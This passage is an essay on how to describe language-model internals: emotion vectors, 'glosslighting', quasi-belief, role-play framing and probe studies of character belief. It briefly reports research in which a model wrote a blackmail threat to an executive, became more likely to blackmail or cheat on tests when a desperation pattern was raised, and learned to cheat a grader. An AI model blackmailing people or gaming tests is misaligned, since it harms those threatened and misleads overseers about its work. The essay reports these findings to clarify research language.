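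"Functional" is also ambiguous, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) asks what it means. Anthropic calls the representations functional because they influence the model's behaviour. By that standard, the "Texas" features in Haiku are functional too. A stricter reading would require the states to do for Claude what emotions do for people, and there is some evidence against that. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including other people's. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again while it wrote its threat. The researchers didn't find lasting activity that holds the assistant's own emotional state, although they note that the model could track one by attending to earlier tokens. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore describes the evidence as being about emotion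 concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". "Claude blackmailed him because it was desperate" leaves all of this out. "Raising the activity of a pattern associated with desperation made blackmail more common" is longer but still easy to read.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, object to the practice of giving familiar words narrow definitions. They use "glosslighting" for using a redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while being able to retreat to the narrow definition if challenged. One of their examples is the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularised chain-of-thought prompting. The text leaves open whether the network is actually "reasoning" (the paper's quotation marks), but the title states that such prompting "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that researchers always do this on purpose.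 Ambiguous words attract attention and funding, so they spread regardless of intent.

This is a good criticism of that title, but it is too broad as a criticism of technical vocabulary in general. Their examples include "planning", "agent" and "language model", so someone who avoided every word on the list would have trouble naming the subject. They also rely mostly on argument to claim that such words mislead the public, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* found that editing them out of articles had little effect.

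Readers can check for glosslighting by replacing the word with its definition and seeing whether the conclusions still follow. Anthropic suggests that models might cheat less if developers taught them not to associate failing software tests with desperation. This still makes sense if "desperation" means a pattern of activations, because adding that pattern made the model cheat more. The substitution works less well for the announcement's heading "Toward models with healthier psychology", because the definition gives no way to tell a healthy pattern from an unhealthy one.

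Chalmers's prefix "quasi-" is meant to be more neutral. Congdon explains that quasi-belief has the same definition that interpretivists, who follow Dennett's approach, give for belief. Interpretivists offer it as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers only stipulates what a new word means. Someone can therefore write that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without taking a side on whether it believes anything. However, many readers will take "quasi-" to mean "not really", which is taking a side. The prefix is also the same for every model and every topic. Someone who reads "Mistral quasi-believes that Palermo is in the south" can't tell whether the answer would change if the question were worded differently, which is usually what they need to know.

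### The character believes it

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write that avoiding words like "knows" often makes prose "clumsy and hard to follow", but that taking them literally exaggerates how similar chatbots are to people. They propose describing a chatbot as playing a character and applying such words to the character.

Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and can't look anything up. It says that France are the champions. If a person said this, we would conclude that they had a false belief. Shanahan and colleagues would say instead that the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, when France won. From this description, we can correctly predict that the model will be right about older tournaments.

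They use the game of twenty questions to show why the verb doesn't suit the model. A chatbot asked to think of an object can answer every question consistently without ever having chosen one. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. "It was thinking of a teapot" would then be false, because several objects were still possible after the answers had narrowed the range. In their view the chatbot's character is also a range of possibilities that narrows during the conversation, which makes the chatbot more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. They note that a model could avoid this by recording its object in hidden text. Many current models write text before they answer, so a model could write "teapot" there and stick to it, provided the software kept that text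 for later turns.

"Plays" is also a word for something people do. An actor playing Macbeth knows that she isn't Macbeth. Shanahan and colleagues don't want to attribute that knowledge to the model, and they reject the idea of a hidden performer with its own agenda, but many readers will imagine one when they read that a model is only playing a part. The phrase can also make the behaviour sound harmless. If a chatbot with access to email plays a blackmailer, somebody receives a real threat, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between acting and playing at acting then "starts to look a little moot".

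Later writers also disagree about whether a character can believe anything. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* calls the two positions illusionism and realism about characters. Changing "the model believes" to "the character believes" therefore replaces a dispute about models with one about characters.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) offers some evidence on the question in its title. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. They wrote false statements that each character would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

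After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the scores of the false statements rose by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model maintained the statements 14 percent of the time. Falsehoods that the character would have accepted did score higher than ones it would have rejected, so the role-play had some effect. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then maintained the statements 62 percent of the time when challenged. In a separate experiment, training that made the model broadly malicious raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

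Researchers can therefore test the claim that "the character believes in the aether, but the model doesn't". It was roughly right after lighter training and less so after heavier training. This matters for the assistant character because developers train models much more thoroughly to be the assistant than anyone trains them to be Darwin. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before this assistant training. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions end up affecting the actor's own behaviour.

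Sturgeon and colleagues use "believe" in their title and define it in a footnote as a combination of probe scores, how often the model stands by a statement, and how far it reasons from that statement. These measures don't always agree. The malicious model's probe scores had moved more than twice as far as those of the model with thorough character training, but it stood by a smaller share of statements, 56 percent. The two models were tested on different statements, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to report the measures separately instead of combining them into one word.

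### Words from the machine room

The remaining option is to write only about weights, activations and probabilities. For the feature that De Sabbata and colleagues found for southern Italy, the full description would begin like this:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

Here the a's are Mistral's activations for a place name, averaged over its tokens, and z is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets all but the largest values to zero. The w's and b are numbers set during the autoencoder's training. A printout of all 4,097 would be accurate, but a geographer would learn nothing about Italy from it. The useful fact is that z is high for Cosenza and Palermo and low for Milan, and stating it requires a word for what Cosenza and Palermo have in common.

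Technical vocabulary also contains human comparisons, as Floridi and Nobre's examples showed. "Learning" is easy to avoid, since "training changed the weights" means the same thing. "Attention" is harder to avoid, because readers need the established name to look up the formula. Writers can keep it as a noun for the mechanism and avoid "the model pays attention to", which sounds deliberate.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a "representation", though it sounds like the most neutral of these words. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several rival theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* On an informational theory, activations represent southern Italy if they carry information about whether a place is there, and De Sabbata's feature probably qualifies. Structural theories require relations among the activations to mirror relations among the places, which a single number can hardly do.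 Teleosemantic theories require that training selected the state because it tracked southern Italy, and nobody has tested that. Interpretability researchers generally use the word in the informational sense, and they can write "carries information about" when the difference matters.

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* is about interface design, but its standard for metaphors is helpful here too. A good metaphor should make the differences between people and models as obvious as the similarities, and should help users anticipate what a system will do without knowing how it works in detail. A list of weights doesn't help users anticipate anything, while "thinks" makes the similarities more obvious than the differences. "Emotion vector" does fairly well on both counts, because "emotion" suggests what to expect and "vector" is a reminder that it is a list of numbers. Freire and colleagues similarly call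 for concepts that reflect how AI systems are organised and what they have demonstrably done.

### Southern Italy in five sentences

To make the options easier to compare, the table applies them all to the same finding, the southern Italy feature. De Sabbata and colleagues observed this feature without changing it or asking Mistral any questions.

| Sentence | What it asserts | What would refute it | What a lay reader might wrongly infer |
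|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the words: "Researchers analysed a text generator's intermediate values and found a number that is high for southern Italian place names." | The number and the places go together | Northern names that score just as high | Somebody designed the software to sort places |
| Qualifying the word: "Mistral has a functional concept of southern Italy." | Something in the model responds to the south and affects its output | Changing the feature, and any others like it, makes no difference to what the model writes | The model knows what the south is like |
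| Changing the subject: "The assistant character regards southern Italy as a region." | Its answers group southern places together | Answers that group the places differently whenever the question changes | A lasting someone holds this opinion |
| Describing the mechanism: "One feature computed from layer 15 is high for prompts that name places in southern Italy and low for the other prompts tested." | The same as the first sentence, but with the layer and the limits of the test | Rerunning the prompts gives a different pattern | The feature responds to nothing except southern Italy |
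| "The model thinks of southern Italy as a region." | Any of the above, or more | Nothing in particular, until the writer says what it means | The model has a picture of the south, or a view on where it begins |

The evidence supports only the sentence with replaced words and the one about the mechanism. To justify "functional concept", researchers would have to intervene on the feature. The later interventions by De Sabbata and colleagues were about the word "near", in a different model. The sentence about the character describes answers that nobody collected. It may well be true, since most models could list the regions of southern Italy on request, but this experiment isn't evidence for it.

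The word "prompts" is necessary even in the sentence about the mechanism, because each Italian prompt also named a province, and the feature may respond only to the province name.

The cautious sentences are less helpful for planning experiments. "The model thinks of southern Italy as a region" is a poor report, but it suggests what to test next. If the model does treat the south as a unit, then raising the feature while it writes about Milan might make it mention Calabrian food or a hotter climate. Telling it something about trains in Puglia might change what it then writes about trains in Sicily. A researcher who only ever wrote that z is high for certain prompts might not think of these experiments. Using the mental verb while planning does little harm if the published report uses a narrower one.

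Two sentences would be enough for a newspaper: "Inside the model, researchers found a number that is high when the text names a place in southern Italy. They did not test whether it affects what the model writes." The second sentence prevents more misunderstandings than any choice of verb in the first.

### Before choosing a verb

These comparisons raise several questions. One is what the subject of the verb is. It could be the weights, one conversation, a character or, for De Sabbata's feature, a second network that the researchers trained. Another is whether anyone changed the activations or only read them. On the ladder of verbs, "uses" and "plans" require that someone changed them, and "encodes" doesn't.

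Researchers can also ask what result would have made the verb wrong. If Lindsey and colleagues had found that suppressing "rabbit" left the line of verse unchanged, they could not have written that the model plans. A researcher who can't think of any such result for "understands" is probably expressing an attitude to the model rather than reporting an experiment. Another check is whether a much simpler system would pass the same test. If a satnav or a table of word vectors would pass, either the verb means very little or the test was too easy.

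Bender and Inie's point about agency suggests asking who else a sentence about a model should mention. "The model learned to cheat" may be accurate, but "OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that its grader didn't check for" shows readers who could have prevented it.

Finally, when someone quotes only a paper's title, any qualification made elsewhere in the paper is lost. Wei and colleagues put their caveat about reasoning in the body of their paper, and Sturgeon and colleagues define "believe" in a footnote. "Emotion concepts" needs no footnote, because the phrase itself limits the claim.
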